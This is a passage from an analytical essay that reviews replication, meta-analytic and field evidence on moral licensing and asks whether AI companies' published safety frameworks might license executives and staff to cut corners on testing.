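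The researchers found this effect in a comparison they hadn't planned. They had intended to test whether the credential affected men and women differently, as it had in the original survey, and it didn't. After seeing the results, they added the simpler comparison because they wanted more effects to track over the academic term. A gap that clear among 3,134 people is unlikely to be luck. But researchers who choose a test after seeing the data are more likely to choose one that finds an effect, so the result is weaker evidence than a planned one would have been.

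*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the other main experiment, in which participants choose a standout applicant and then answer a question about a second job. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before data collection, so the team couldn't change its tests to suit the results. The final sample was 932 Americans recruited online.

When the second question concerned race, the effect was close to zero, between 0.02 and 0.08 depending on whom the researchers excluded. When it concerned sex, the effect was reversed, between −0.38 and −0.50. People who had been able to choose a woman for the earlier job then favoured a man less, which is moral consistency. In the editor's verdict on the project, *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, Chambers (2024) called it a "resounding non-replication".

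The team also found no evidence that credentials work better within one area than across areas. When the next question was about sex, a credential about race did no worse than a credential about sex. But neither credential had an effect, so we can't learn much from the comparison about where credentials work best.

One of the reviewers, Štěpán Bahník, who had also worked on the green-shopping repeats, wondered whether participants still see the hiring task as they did in 2001. Participants then may have felt that they were choosing the woman or the Black applicant despite her sex or his race, while participants now may feel that they are doing so because of it. In the new experiment, people were more likely to choose the standout applicant when that person was Black or female than when he was a White man, which fits Bahník's suggestion. The original experiment showed no significant difference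 of this kind.

If Bahník is right, the new participants may have been expressing a preference and then carried it into the next decision, which makes the experiment weaker evidence about what happens when people feel they have proved their fairness. Nobody asked the students in 2001 how virtuous their choice felt, so there is no way to check. The meaning of a safety credential could change in the same way. Publishing a safety framework might feel admirable when few companies do it and routine once customers or regulators expect it.

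Another reviewer, Ethan Meyers, argued in the exchange published with Chambers (2023), *Revisiting moral licensing*, that the original experiment might never have tested moral credentials. Credentials are supposed to change how people interpret a doubtful act, but Monin and Miller had measured only whether people were willing to commit it. Xiao's team proposed extra questions in response, about how good the hiring choice was and how prejudiced the later preference seemed.

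### What a small experiment can show

A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. It can also exaggerate one, and exaggerated results are the most likely to be published.

A typical experiment in this field has roughly 40 people in the good-deed group and 40 in the neutral group. Individuals differ, so even if the good deed does nothing, the two groups' averages will rarely match. The usual size of this random difference is the square root of 1/40 + 1/40, or about 0.22 standard deviations. Researchers normally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a gap at least as large less than 5% of the time. That requires a gap about twice the usual random difference, or roughly 0.44 standard deviations.

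If the true effect is 0.31, most experiments of this size will measure an effect below 0.44 and fail. The rest will succeed because chance raised the measured effect, so they will all report an effect that is too large. The table shows the results under three assumptions about the true effect.

| True effect (*d*) | Chance of a significant licensing result | Average effect among the significant results |
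|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | about 28% | about 0.59 |
| 0.11 | about 7% | about 0.55 |
| 0 | 2.5% | about 0.53 |

A reader who sees only the successful experiments will find effects between 0.5 and 0.6 in all three cases, even if licensing doesn't exist. The cases differ in how many experiments fail. If the true effect is 0.31, there should be two or three failures for every success, and if it is zero, there should be 39. A reader who doesn't know how many failures researchers left unpublished can't tell which case applies.

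Detecting a small effect takes a very large experiment. As a rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is 16 divided by the square of the effect size. That is about 1,300 people per group for an effect of 0.11, compared with about 165 for an effect of 0.31. In the earlier example of participants who donate $5.00 on average, an effect of 0.11 would lower donations by 22 cents.

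Blanken's donation experiment with 105 students had about 35 people in each group, so it had only a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, and its failure means little by itself. The online version, with more than 300 people per group, had about a 97% chance, so its failure is good evidence against an effect of 0.31 for that writing task. But it would usually have missed an effect of 0.11. Many Labs 3 was large enough to detect an effect of 0.11 fairly reliably, and it was also the repeat that found some licensing. That result is compatible with a very small effect of credentials on hiring preferences, but such an effect wouldn't explain the reversal that Xiao's team found for sex.

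### Pooling the studies and correcting for missing ones

Combining many small experiments reduces random error, but the average will still be too high if experiments that found no effect are left out. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, which estimated the effect at 0.31, showed signs of this bias, because its published studies had larger effects than its unpublished ones. Rotella and colleagues later found a wider gap in a larger pool, where 88 published effects averaged 0.26 and 67 unpublished ones averaged 0.02.

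Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to estimate what the average effect would be if no studies were missing. They started with the data from a 2017 meta-analysis by Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, who had estimated an effect of 0.32, and found several errors. The largest involved Mazar and Zhong's experiment, which the 2017 data listed twice, with effect sizes of 3.2 and 3.5 instead of about 0.52.

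Mazar and Zhong had accidentally labeled a standard error as a standard deviation. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size, so with about 40 people per group it is roughly a sixth as large. The effect size is the gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation, so the mistake made the effect look about six times too big. After Kuper and Bott fixed such errors and removed duplicates, 76 effects remained, averaging 0.27.

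Kuper and Bott then applied two corrections for publication bias. One, PET-PEESE, compares studies of different sizes. If the pool includes all results, small studies should vary more than large ones but have about the same average. If small studies were included mainly when chance inflated their results, their average will be higher. PET-PEESE fits a line from the least precise studies to the most precise and extends it to estimate the effect in a study with no random error. For their data, that estimate was −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

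A selection model estimates how likely a nonsignificant result is to enter the pool, together with the average effect and how much the true effects vary. If researchers publish every significant result but only a quarter of the others, each nonsignificant study in the pool represents about four, and giving it that extra weight lowers the average. Using a selection model, Kuper and Bott estimated an effect of 0.18, which was clearly above zero.

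They thought −0.05 might be too low and 0.18 too high. PET-PEESE treats the larger effects in small studies as a product of selective publication, but small studies may differ in other ways. If researchers tend to run small experiments face to face and large ones online, and licensing is stronger face to face, the method would remove part of a real effect.

There is still some reason to take PET-PEESE seriously. Kuper and Bott cite the case of ego depletion, the idea that using willpower on one task leaves less for the next. A meta-analysis of almost 200 studies estimated that effect at 0.62, but a later estimate using PET-PEESE was near zero. Two large replication projects then found no effect.

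Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had argued that publication bias couldn't explain their result, because it would take 4,531 unpublished studies that found no effect to cancel it out. Kuper and Bott reject this calculation because it assumes that the missing studies average zero. If the true effect is zero and researchers publish the studies that came out positive by luck, the unpublished ones must average less than zero, and far fewer of them would be enough to cancel out the result.

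Ferguson and colleagues found another source of bias in the two earlier meta-analyses, which included only experiments by researchers who had predicted licensing. Both left out experiments with much the same design by researchers who expected consistency. Ferguson's team included these experiments and collected 217 effects from 31,242 people. Their pool contained foot-in-the-door studies, which reliably showed consistency. Without them, the average licensing effect was 0.11, according to Rotella and colleagues.

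Ferguson's team found reliable licensing, with an effect of 0.25, only where the second task measured bad behavior, such as cheating. They didn't find it where the task measured a shortfall in good behavior, such as a smaller donation. At an AI company, skipping a promised test would resemble cheating, while declining to fund an extra safety project would be more like giving less. If the distinction holds, a safety credential should do more to encourage skipping the test than declining the project. But Urban's team measured cheating directly in three experiments and found no licensing.

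We can compare the estimates using the invented AI lab, where 50 out of 100 managers with no safety record approve a cut in testing. If managers' willingness to approve follows a bell curve and a good record shifts the whole curve, an effect of 0.31 would raise approvals to about 62, an effect of 0.18 to about 57, and an effect of 0.11 to about 54. An effect of −0.05 would lower them to about 48. Four extra approvals in a hundred could still matter on a close vote, but nobody could detect them by watching one company.

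### The Berkeley audit

Donnelly and colleagues chose at random which licensing studies to repeat. This kept them from favoring any studies they already doubted, which would have made the field look worse than it is. The work began in a seminar at the University of California, Berkeley, where 22 doctoral students each repeated one study.

The team began with 224 articles, drawn from two reviews of the field and from papers citing one of those reviews. They kept experiments that tried to produce licensing and could run online, which left about 110 studies from 53 papers. They put the papers in random order and assigned them to the students. Each student registered a plan in advance and recruited two and a half times as many people as the original study had, while a second student checked the survey and the analysis. The team set one study aside because the meaning of its materials had changed.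 They counted a study as two findings if licensing was predicted in one condition but not in another, which brought the total to 25.

Of the original findings, 73% showed licensing, 4% showed consistency and 24% showed neither. Of the 25 findings from the repeats, two (8%) showed licensing, 20% showed consistency and 72% showed neither. One of the two licensing findings was only marginally significant, so only one clearly showed licensing.

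One licensing finding came from a 2020 study by Berger and others, in which people who had earned money through a socially minded online platform reported their income less honestly. The other, a marginal finding from Greene and Low, also involved immoral behavior. Both fit Ferguson's conclusion that licensing shows up in bad acts. The five consistency findings all concerned the environment or charitable giving. The sample also included an experiment in which people judged whether a company had made progress on ethical or humanitarian initiatives, but neither licensing finding came from it.

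Two successes out of 25 is roughly what we would expect if licensing had a very small effect. Suppose a typical original study had 80 participants, so that its repeat had 200. The repeat would have about a 59% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31 and a 12% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11. Across 25 findings, we would expect about 15 successes if the true effect were 0.31, and about three if it were 0.11. The audit is therefore strong evidence against the larger figure, at least online, but it can hardly distinguish 0.11 from zero.

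The consistency findings are harder to explain by chance. If good deeds made no difference in any of the experiments, we would expect fewer than one of the 25 repeats to show significant consistency, but five did. At least some good deeds probably lead to more good deeds.

Other figures from the audit are consistent with what small samples tend to produce. The effects shrank in 80% of the repeats. They pointed the same way as the original in 64%, but 25 coin tosses would come up heads at least that often about one time in nine. The team also calculated that the original studies had a median chance of 11% of detecting effects of the size found in the repeats.

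Donnelly and colleagues suggest that either the effects are real but smaller than the original researchers thought, or many of the original findings were false positives. They recommend that researchers establish one reliable demonstration of licensing before extending the idea to new areas. They presented the audit as slides in 2024 and don't appear to have published it in a journal. The audit's main limitation is that every repeat took place online, which defenders of licensing consider decisive.

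### Does licensing need an audience?

Rotella and colleagues argue that researchers stopped finding licensing partly because they moved their experiments from laboratories to the internet. Someone taking a survey alone at home has no audience, so the reputation account gives no reason to expect licensing there.

A meta-analysis of 155 effects from 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants, tested whether being observed changes the licensing effect. Two trained coders rated how closely participants were observed. People who answered directly to an experimenter counted as observed, those who shared a room with others as partly observed, and those who were alone as unobserved. Before correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.65 for observed participants, 0.27 for partly observed ones and 0.13 for unobserved ones.

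The team then corrected for publication bias by averaging 36 statistical models with different assumptions about which results were missing. The effect fell to 0.51 for observed participants and to −0.01 for unobserved ones. The evidence favored licensing by about nine to one in the observed experiments and favored no effect by a similar ratio in the unobserved ones. At the invented lab, an effect of 0.51 would mean about 70 approvals instead of 50.

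If this difference is real, it would explain why Urban, Xiao and the Berkeley students failed to replicate the effect even if the early researchers were right. It would also make those failures less relevant to AI companies, where people make decisions in meetings, in front of colleagues who know the company's history. Rotella and her coauthors had predicted the pattern, and the two coders agreed closely.

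Their case still rests on a comparison between different experiments, an approach they call correlational. The original researchers did not randomly assign people to answer in public or in private. The experiments in which people were observed may have differed from the others in topic, period, participants or how carefully they were run, and any of these differences could have affected the results. The coders knew the hypothesis, although they probably didn't know the size of the effects. They couldn't rate 35 of the studies because the descriptions gave too little detail.

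The observed experiments were also few and small, with 11 effects from 546 people, or about 50 people each, while the unobserved experiments averaged more than 200. With 25 people in each group, an experiment must measure an effect of about 0.57 to be significant. If researchers reported only significant licensing results from experiments of that size, the average would be nearly 0.7 even if the true effect were zero, which is close to the uncorrected average of 0.65 for observed participants.

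That resemblance doesn't prove that the observed effect is false. The 36 models were meant to allow for selective reporting, and they gave only weak evidence of it among the observed experiments. But 11 small studies provide little information about what is missing. The plausible range for the corrected effect is 0.00 to 0.79, or from no licensing to a very strong effect. When the team tried six other sets of starting assumptions, the estimates fell between 0.22 and 0.47, and five of the six supported the team's conclusion.

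Some further evidence comes from where the experiments took place. Among the unobserved experiments, those run in person showed an effect of 0.25, while those run online showed 0.06. Being in a laboratory might make people feel watched even when nobody is looking. However, the difference just missed statistical significance, and these figures are not corrected for publication bias. Blanken's Dutch students also showed no licensing even though they came to a laboratory, where they filled in paper questionnaires at separate desks or in cubicles.

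More direct evidence on reputation is limited. In Monin and Miller's small third experiment, students seemed just as licensed in front of someone who didn't know about their good deed. Xiao and colleagues measured how much participants worried about other people's opinions. If a credential works by calming that worry, it should weaken the link between worrying and hiding a questionable preference. The study found no evidence that it did, but the participants were online and so had little audience to worry about.

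Some of Rotella's other comparisons don't fit the theories behind licensing. The effect was about the same whether the later act was clear or ambiguous, though theorists had expected credentials to work best for ambiguous acts. Whether the good and bad acts belonged to the same area of life also made no significant difference. Another comparison, closer to the case of a published safety framework, found an effect of 0.53 in experiments where people only stated a good intention, against 0.26 where they had done something good. But the figure for intentions is again uncorrected and comes from just five effects, and the differences between the types of good deed were not significant overall.

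A single experiment could test the audience explanation. Researchers would randomly assign people to do either a good deed or a neutral task, and to act either alone or in front of an observer who stays the same throughout. If the effect is 0.51 in public and zero in private, about 120 people in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is fewer people than Xiao's team recruited. Rotella and colleagues call for large experiments with plans registered in advance, and recommend keeping the same observer because a new one wouldn't know what the participant had done.

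Even if such an experiment succeeded, it would support only a limited claim about AI companies. Rotella's team suggest that keeping a good reputation takes less effort than earning one, so a person whom others already trust can behave slightly worse and keep that trust. They don't expect anyone to behave badly enough to lose it. At the invented lab, managers might cut the tests from eight weeks to seven in front of colleagues who admire the lab's record. Cutting them to one week would put the lab's reputation at risk, and a rival's launch date would explain that cut better than moral licensing would.

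## Experiments with workers, advisers and managers

Most of the experiments so far asked participants to answer questions or divide small sums of money. Some economists and management researchers have instead hired people for real jobs, told only some of them that the employer does good works, and recorded who cheated. If the workers who were told cheat more, they may be treating the employer's good works as a moral credential of their own.

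### Transcribers with a charitable employer

*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2017) reports the experiment that most directly supports this idea. List and Momeni hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, without telling them that the job was a study. Each worker had to transcribe ten images of text from old German books, each about 30 words long. They chose German to make the job harder and duller.

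Workers could easily cheat in two ways. They received 10% of their wage as soon as they accepted the contract, so they could take the money and leave. They could also skip any image by reporting it as illegible, with no loss of pay. About one image in ten was too blurred to read, and the rest were easy. List and Momeni had already approved every worker's submission on the website, so cheating couldn't damage anyone's rating there.

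Workers in the main comparison earned $1.20. Some read nothing about charity, while others learned that the firm donated the equivalent of 5% of its wage bill to UNICEF's education programs. For one group of these workers, the message added that the firm gave "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". If people license themselves by taking credit for the donation, this wording should increase cheating, because it gives workers some of the credit.

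List and Momeni also built a model in which a charitable employer could make workers either more or less honest. A worker chooses a level of cheating, *X*, to maximize

*U* = *W* − *G*(*X*, *CSR*) + *B*(*X*) − *A*(*W*, *CSR*) × *X*

*W* is the wage, *B* is what the worker gains from cheating, such as free time, and *G* is guilt. *A* is how kind the worker thinks the employer is, and it multiplies *X* because cheating a kind employer feels worse than cheating a mean one. The firm's good works (*CSR*) reduce guilt but make the employer seem kinder.

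A worker keeps cheating until the gain from skipping one more image no longer outweighs the added guilt and disloyalty. Good works therefore increase cheating if they lower the guilt attached to each further image by more than they raise gratitude:

∂²*G*/∂*X*∂*CSR* + ∂*A*/∂*CSR* < 0

Suppose a worker would save time worth 10 cents to her by skipping an image, but would give up 8 cents to avoid feeling guilty about it and 3 cents to avoid feeling disloyal. These total 11 cents, so she transcribes the image. If news of the donation lowers the guilt to 5 cents and raises the disloyalty to 4, the total falls to 9 cents and she skips the image. If the guilt falls only to 7.5 cents and the disloyalty still rises to 4, the total rises to 11.5 cents, and she has more reason than before to transcribe it.

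The table shows the results for the four groups that earned $1.20. List and Momeni counted workers as cheaters if they reported a readable image as illegible or accepted the contract without finishing the job.

| What workers read about the donation | Cheaters | Called a readable image illegible | Images cheated on per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.9% | 5.6% | 1.54 |
| The firm donates | 24.7% | 7.3% | 1.74 |
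| The firm donates on behalf of workers | 27.1% | 10.1% | 1.69 |
| The firm donates (shown before workers accepted the contract) | 22.6% | 7.6% | 1.49 |

In the two groups that read about the donation after accepting the contract, 25.9% of workers cheated. If the donation made no difference, a rate this far above 20.9% would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The difference of five percentage points is an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations, close to the more cautious laboratory estimates. These workers were alone at their computers with no reputation at stake, so any licensing would have had to work through their self-image.

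Most of the people counted as cheaters had not finished, which isn't always dishonest, since a worker may get interrupted or give up. The donation had no clear effect on how many people failed to finish. It had a clearer effect on lying about legibility, which rose from 5.6% of workers to 8.7% across the same two groups. The accuracy of the transcriptions didn't change.

The working paper version of List and Momeni's *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports more than 3,000 workers and a 20% rise in shirking, while the 2021 journal version reports more than 1,500 workers and a 24% rise. The two versions seem to use different selections from the same data. The working paper covers six groups, in which 3,022 workers accepted the contract. Of these, 1,514 were in the group that read nothing about charity or the two groups that read about it after accepting. Comparing those groups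 gives a rise in shirking from 20.9% to 25.9%, which is a 24% increase. Adding the group that saw the message before accepting reduces the increase to about 19%, which is probably the source of the working paper's 20% figure. The difference then narrowly misses statistical significance, so the strength of the finding depends on which groups are included.

The comparison between the two wordings is the most direct test of licensing, and it was inconclusive. With the "on behalf of" wording, 27.1% of workers cheated, compared with 24.7% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence of an effect was stronger for lies about legibility (10.1% against 7.3%), where chance would produce such a gap about 11% of the time. List and Momeni call this suggestive evidence. They acknowledge that workers might instead have expected a charitable employer to be lenient or to check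 their work less, which would increase cheating without making it feel less wrong.

They also divided a fixed budget of $1.26 per worker between wages and charity. The share of workers who cheated was 19.8% when all the money went to wages, 24.7% when 6 cents went to charity and 30.0% when 36 cents did. But the workers in the last group earned only 90 cents, and no group earned 90 cents without a donation, so low pay may explain much of the increase.

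### Similar workers, opposite results

In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2018) used the same website to hire 697 people to make five market research calls for a fictional eyewear company. The researchers owned all the phone numbers and let every call go to voicemail, so they knew who had really left a message. Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold, while the others read that it gave customers a second pair free.

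More than 60% of the workers lied at least once. On average they falsely reported 2.5 of the five voicemails, but those working for the charitable company falsely reported about 0.4 fewer than the others, after adjustment for differences such as sex and income. Asking workers to sign an honor code had a similar effect. Neither measure reduced false claims for the 25-cent bonus that workers could earn by completing a survey with someone.

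Burbano and Chiles also asked about 200 full-time employees to imagine doing this job. The company's charity had no average effect on how likely they said they were to lie. It lowered that likelihood among those who agreed that the employer was doing good and raised it among those who didn't. How bad they felt about lying to the employer partly explained this pattern, which challenges the assumption in List and Momeni's model that an employer's good works reduce guilt. The charity also didn't make people feel that they themselves were doing good, as a borrowed credential would require. However, participants judged the employer after saying how likely they were to lie, so some may have judged it harshly to excuse their answer.

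Distrust of a company's motives can produce behavior that resembles moral licensing. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes research by Cassar and Meier in which workers thought better of a company that simply gave to charity than of one that gave after market research showed a business benefit. If an AI company's engineers see its safety framework as marketing, they might ignore it out of cynicism rather than a feeling that it had earned them leeway.

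In the larger experiment in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021), 3,907 workers entered information on five interior designers' websites, which the researchers secretly ran. Some workers read that the employer gave 5% of its profits to improve the community and the environment, others read that it valued honesty and fairness, and the rest read neither message. The researchers also told about half of each group that 5% of jobs would be selected for review.

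Among workers who received no warning about reviews, 18.8% of those who read about the donations skipped at least one website, compared with 22.0% of those who read neither message. List and Momeni found a gap of similar size in the opposite direction for a similar message, with the firm's donation associated with a rise from 20.9% to 24.7%. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as either of these about 15% of the time. Together, the two experiments are compatible with an employer's donations having no effect on honesty.

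Burbano and Chiles found a clearer reduction, of about five percentage points, after adjusting for differences between workers, including how long each took to finish. But people who skip websites finish sooner, so the time taken is partly a result of the shirking, and adjusting for it can distort the estimate. The reduction was also clearer when they left out the 10% of workers who had spent the least time on the page with the message.

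The messages about values did little to reduce misconduct further among workers who expected reviews. These workers were less likely to agree that the employer trusted its staff (72% against 78%), and Burbano and Chiles suspect that sensing this distrust made it harder for them to feel they shared its values. An AI company that relies on both a mission and internal audits might likewise gain less from combining them than it expects.

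Workers who reported more volunteering and charitable giving were three percentage points more likely to cheat by skipping websites and four points more likely to cheat by falsely claiming a bonus. Burbano and Chiles propose that people's own good deeds license them to cheat, but their employer's do not. They argue that List and Momeni found licensing only when the wording gave workers personal credit. But the effects of List and Momeni's two wordings didn't differ reliably, so their experiment can't establish that personal credit makes the difference.

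Dishonesty could also explain the link with volunteering, since people who lie about their work may lie about their good deeds too. Burbano and Chiles surveyed the workers again four months later under another employer's name, and the roughly half who replied gave similar answers. This makes it unlikely that cheats had invented good deeds at the time to feel better, but it doesn't rule out habitual exaggeration.

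If a person's own deeds matter more, a researcher who built an AI company's safety tests would have more moral credit to draw on than a colleague in sales. Chicago Booth also reports work by Yam and others, which found that employees who helped colleagues because of outside pressure felt more entitled and later admitted to more misconduct, such as taking things from the office. Compulsory safety work might therefore create more licensing than voluntary safety work.

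### Managers with a bonus at stake

Managers resemble the people who approve AI releases more than temporary workers do. For *Bolstering Managers’ Resistance to Temptation via the Firm’s Commitment to Corporate Social Responsibility*, Beaudoin, Cianci and colleagues (2018) recruited 112 managers from executive MBA programs, with an average of 11 years' professional experience. Each imagined running a factory for a company that planned to go public within three months and wanted to keep its costs low to attract investors. They had to decide how much to record that year as the cost of consulting projects worth $3 million, which had just begun and hadn't yet been billed.

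Some managers had a guaranteed bonus, so they had no personal reason to prefer one figure to another. The others earned a bonus for keeping costs below set targets. Their factory was so far below this year's target that they could record the full $3 million and still receive their whole bonus, and doing so would make next year's bonus easier to earn. The chief financial officer didn't know how far below the target the factory was.

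Among these tempted managers, those who read that the company was socially responsible recorded an average of $1.41 million, compared with $1.78 million for those who didn't. Beaudoin and colleagues concluded that the company's good works helped managers resist temptation, which is the opposite of what licensing predicts.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The test of whether social responsibility mattered more under temptation was borderline, with a *p*-value of 0.051. Part of that result came from the managers with guaranteed bonuses, who recorded more when the company was responsible ($0.82 million against $0.59 million), a gap that was not significant on its own. Also, instead of a neutral description, the comparison group read that the company was dedicated to "increasing market share and maximizing profits". This may have encouraged them to be selfish, in which case the responsible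 company only looked better by contrast.

The researchers also treated a decision as ethical when it served the company, which here meant recording lower costs just before a share sale. Investors might disagree, because leaving out costs for work already done makes a company look more profitable than it is. A manager who feels loyal to a responsible employer could be less willing to cheat it and more willing to mislead other people for its benefit.

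### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Experiments on biased advice examine harm to outsiders more directly. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better view sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when they were high.

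The advisers who profited from high estimates gave inflated advice, and they inflated it even more when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra bias, so disclosure left them worse off. Cain and colleagues suggested that the advisers may have felt morally licensed to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned, or may have exaggerated strategically because they expected the estimators to discount their advice. A 2011 follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, again found that disclosure could increase bias and presented evidence for both explanations.

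Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, apparently because they preferred to have nothing to disclose. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could also reduce bias when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put the client first.

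Like disclosing a conflict of interest, publishing a safety framework tells outsiders about a danger without changing what the company gains by taking risks. Executives might feel that anyone who uses the product has had fair warning. But advisers who disclose a conflict have a motive to exaggerate because they expect people to distrust them. A safety framework gives people a reason to trust the company, so this strategic exaggeration shouldn't carry over to companies that expect their safety claims to be believed. It is unclear how much of the effect would remain without it.

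The risk warnings in a share prospectus, such as Anthropic's, are a closer match to an adviser's disclosure. They tell investors why they might lose money, much as an adviser tells a client why the advice might be wrong. But securities law requires companies to describe their main risks, so executives may not feel they deserve moral credit for doing it.

Sah and Loewenstein's result suggests that frameworks could be more useful if they committed companies to publishing a list of every test skipped before a release. Managers who wanted to avoid an embarrassing list would then have a reason to run the tests. A framework that only describes a company's general approach to risk wouldn't give them that reason.

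### When misconduct benefits the employer

List and Momeni's transcribers worked for about 20 minutes and had little time to become attached to the firm. List and Momeni warn that permanent employees, who identify more closely with their employer, might respond differently. Burbano and Chiles expect messages about values to improve behavior more in longer jobs. But stronger attachment could also make it easier for staff to take credit for the company's good deeds, so the experiments with temporary workers don't show which way the effect would go for permanent employees.

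Staff at AI companies have also chosen their employer, sometimes because of its mission. In an experiment by Hedblom, Hickman and List that Chicago Booth describes, 26% more people showed interest in a data-entry job when told it would benefit underprivileged children. People hired with that message also worked faster and for longer. List and Momeni tried to test whether a charitable firm attracts more or less honest workers, but about 95% of people accepted the contract whether or not they had read about the charity. An AI company's mission may attract people who care enough about safety to resist pressure to cut corners, and experiments that randomly assign workers after hiring can't detect that.

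The bigger difference is that skipping an image or a website harms the employer, whereas the worry about AI companies is that staff will approve a risky release or play down a bad test result to help the employer. In List and Momeni's model, gratitude discourages cheating because cheating hurts a kind employer. If the misconduct helps the employer, gratitude encourages it, so the last term of the formula changes from minus to plus. Good works would then increase misconduct in two ways, by reducing guilt and by increasing gratitude. Only a rise in guilt like the one Burbano and Chiles reported would counteract this.

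Even experiments in which good works made workers more honest offer limited reassurance about AI companies. Feeling close to her employer could lead an engineer both to report her expenses honestly and to keep quiet about a failed safety test. Finding more misconduct at a company with a good safety record also wouldn't prove licensing, because loyalty alone could cause it.

An experiment could separate moral licensing from loyalty by hiring people to inspect products for a firm that saves money whenever they pass a faulty one. Some inspectors would read about the firm's safety record, some about how generously it treats its staff, and a control group about its new office. Generous treatment should increase loyalty without suggesting that the firm is careful about safety. If the first two groups felt equally loyal but the first passed more faulty products, loyalty couldn't explain the difference.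 The researchers would also need to check whether the inspectors had assumed that a careful firm's products were less likely to be dangerous.

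## What company records show about executives and industry codes

Management researchers have searched public records of large companies' donations, pollution and scandals for firms that do good and then do harm. These records cover real executives making expensive decisions over many years, which no experiment can match. But researchers can't randomly assign firms to do good, so something other than moral licensing may explain any harm that follows.

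### Executives who display their morality

*License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013) compared the corporate social responsibility (CSR) of 49 large US firms with their later corporate social irresponsibility, meaning actions that harm employees, customers, neighbors or anyone else with a stake in the firm. The data ran from 1996 to 2002, according to *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* (Bouzzine and Lueg, 2022).

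Firms with more good actions on their record later took more harmful ones than similar firms did. Nealon, writing for the University of California, Riverside, puts the difference at roughly one more harmful action for every five additional good ones.

The link was stronger among chief executives who displayed their morality publicly, a trait psychologists call moral identity symbolization. Ormiston and Wong found no significant link among executives who did this little. They suspected that people who mainly want to look moral are more likely to use symbolic good deeds as a license. An AI executive who often speaks publicly about safety might fit that description, although people also speak publicly about things they sincerely care about.

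The sample of 49 firms is small for such a specific claim. At that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the link may well be weaker than it looked. Ormiston and Wong also kept only firms whose chief executives had received at least ten press articles of about 1,000 words, and a scandal can attract that much coverage. They controlled for firm size because large firms do more good and more harm, but an oil company and an insurer with the same number of staff still have very different opportunities to cause harm.

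Writers on this subject often rely on famous cases. In 2008 Tony Hayward, the chief executive of BP, announced that the company's safety record was among the best in the industry, and two years later the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people. People remember his announcement because of the explosion and mostly forget similar ones from firms that had no disaster. Bouzzine and Lueg consider the idea of licensing through corporate social responsibility compellingly confirmed, but the only direct evidence they review is Ormiston and Wong's study and List and Momeni's experiment with transcribers.

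### Firms that beat their benchmark

In *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, Perkins, Liu and colleagues used a much larger sample of 7,412 firm-years (one firm in one year). They set a benchmark for each firm's social performance, based on its own past scores and those of its peers, then measured how its good works and harmful conduct changed over the following year.

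Firms that beat the benchmark cut back on good works and did more harm. When Perkins and colleagues based the benchmark on peers alone, a firm 10 points above it saw its good-works score fall by about 1.2 points and its harm score rise by about 4.2 points over the next year, compared with a firm that had only just met it. Firms that fell short increased their good works and did less harm. Perkins and colleagues argue that executives of a firm with a good record come to see themselves as more moral and then feel entitled to behave worse, while executives of a firm with a poor record try to make amends.

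The pattern was weaker where short-term investors held more of the firm. Estimates in the article's *Supplementary Document* imply that both licensing effects were about 15% smaller when such investors held a fifth of the shares than when they held none. The team attributes this to impatient investors leaving executives less freedom to act on their moral feelings. If that is right, executives at an AI company under heavy financial pressure have less room for licensing than those at a financially comfortable one, because investors would largely determine the company's decisions.

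### Regression to the mean

A firm's score in any year reflects both lasting features, such as its machinery and management, and luck, such as whether a pipe burst. A firm with an exceptionally good score was probably both well run and lucky, and luck tends not to repeat. Its next score is therefore likely to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose scores have the same average and spread every year, and correlate at 0.7 from one year to the next. A firm's expected distance from the average next year is then 0.7 times its distance this year. A firm 10 points above average should be 7 points above it next year, a drop of 3 points. A firm 20 points above should drop 6 points, and a firm 10 points below should gain 3. These changes require no psychological explanation, but to a researcher who plotted them, the best firms would appear to be slacking and the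 worst firms making amends.

This is a serious problem for the company records that Perkins and colleagues used. They measure the outcome as next year's score minus this year's. If good luck raises this year's score, it helps lift the firm above its benchmark and makes the change to next year look worse.

The supplement reports many checks on the result, but none rules out regression to the mean, which the supplement doesn't mention. Subtracting the average change in each firm's industry doesn't remove the effect of the firm's own luck. Comparing each firm with its own long-run average nearly doubled the estimates. For each point above the benchmark, the estimated loss of good works rose from 0.13 to 0.23 points, and the estimated added harm rose from 0.51 to 0.96 points. Regression to the mean could also produce this increase, because a firm's unusually good year is usually followed by an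 ordinary one.

The team also used a separate index of companies' exposure to scandals and other social risks. Firms that were safer than their benchmark lost about 1.06 points for every point of advantage, which the team regards as robust validation. But this check measures the starting point and the outcome with the same index, and regression to the mean is hardest to avoid in that case. Regression would normally return firms only part of the way to the average, so it may not explain the whole estimate.

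It also doesn't obviously explain why short-term investors should matter. Scores may be steadier at the firms these investors choose, which would shrink both rises and falls. Increases in good works after a poor year were in fact smaller at those firms. A cleaner test would use scores from, say, 2015 to 2017 to decide which firms had beaten their benchmark, and then measure the change from 2018 to 2019, so that a lucky score in 2017 could not create a false decline.

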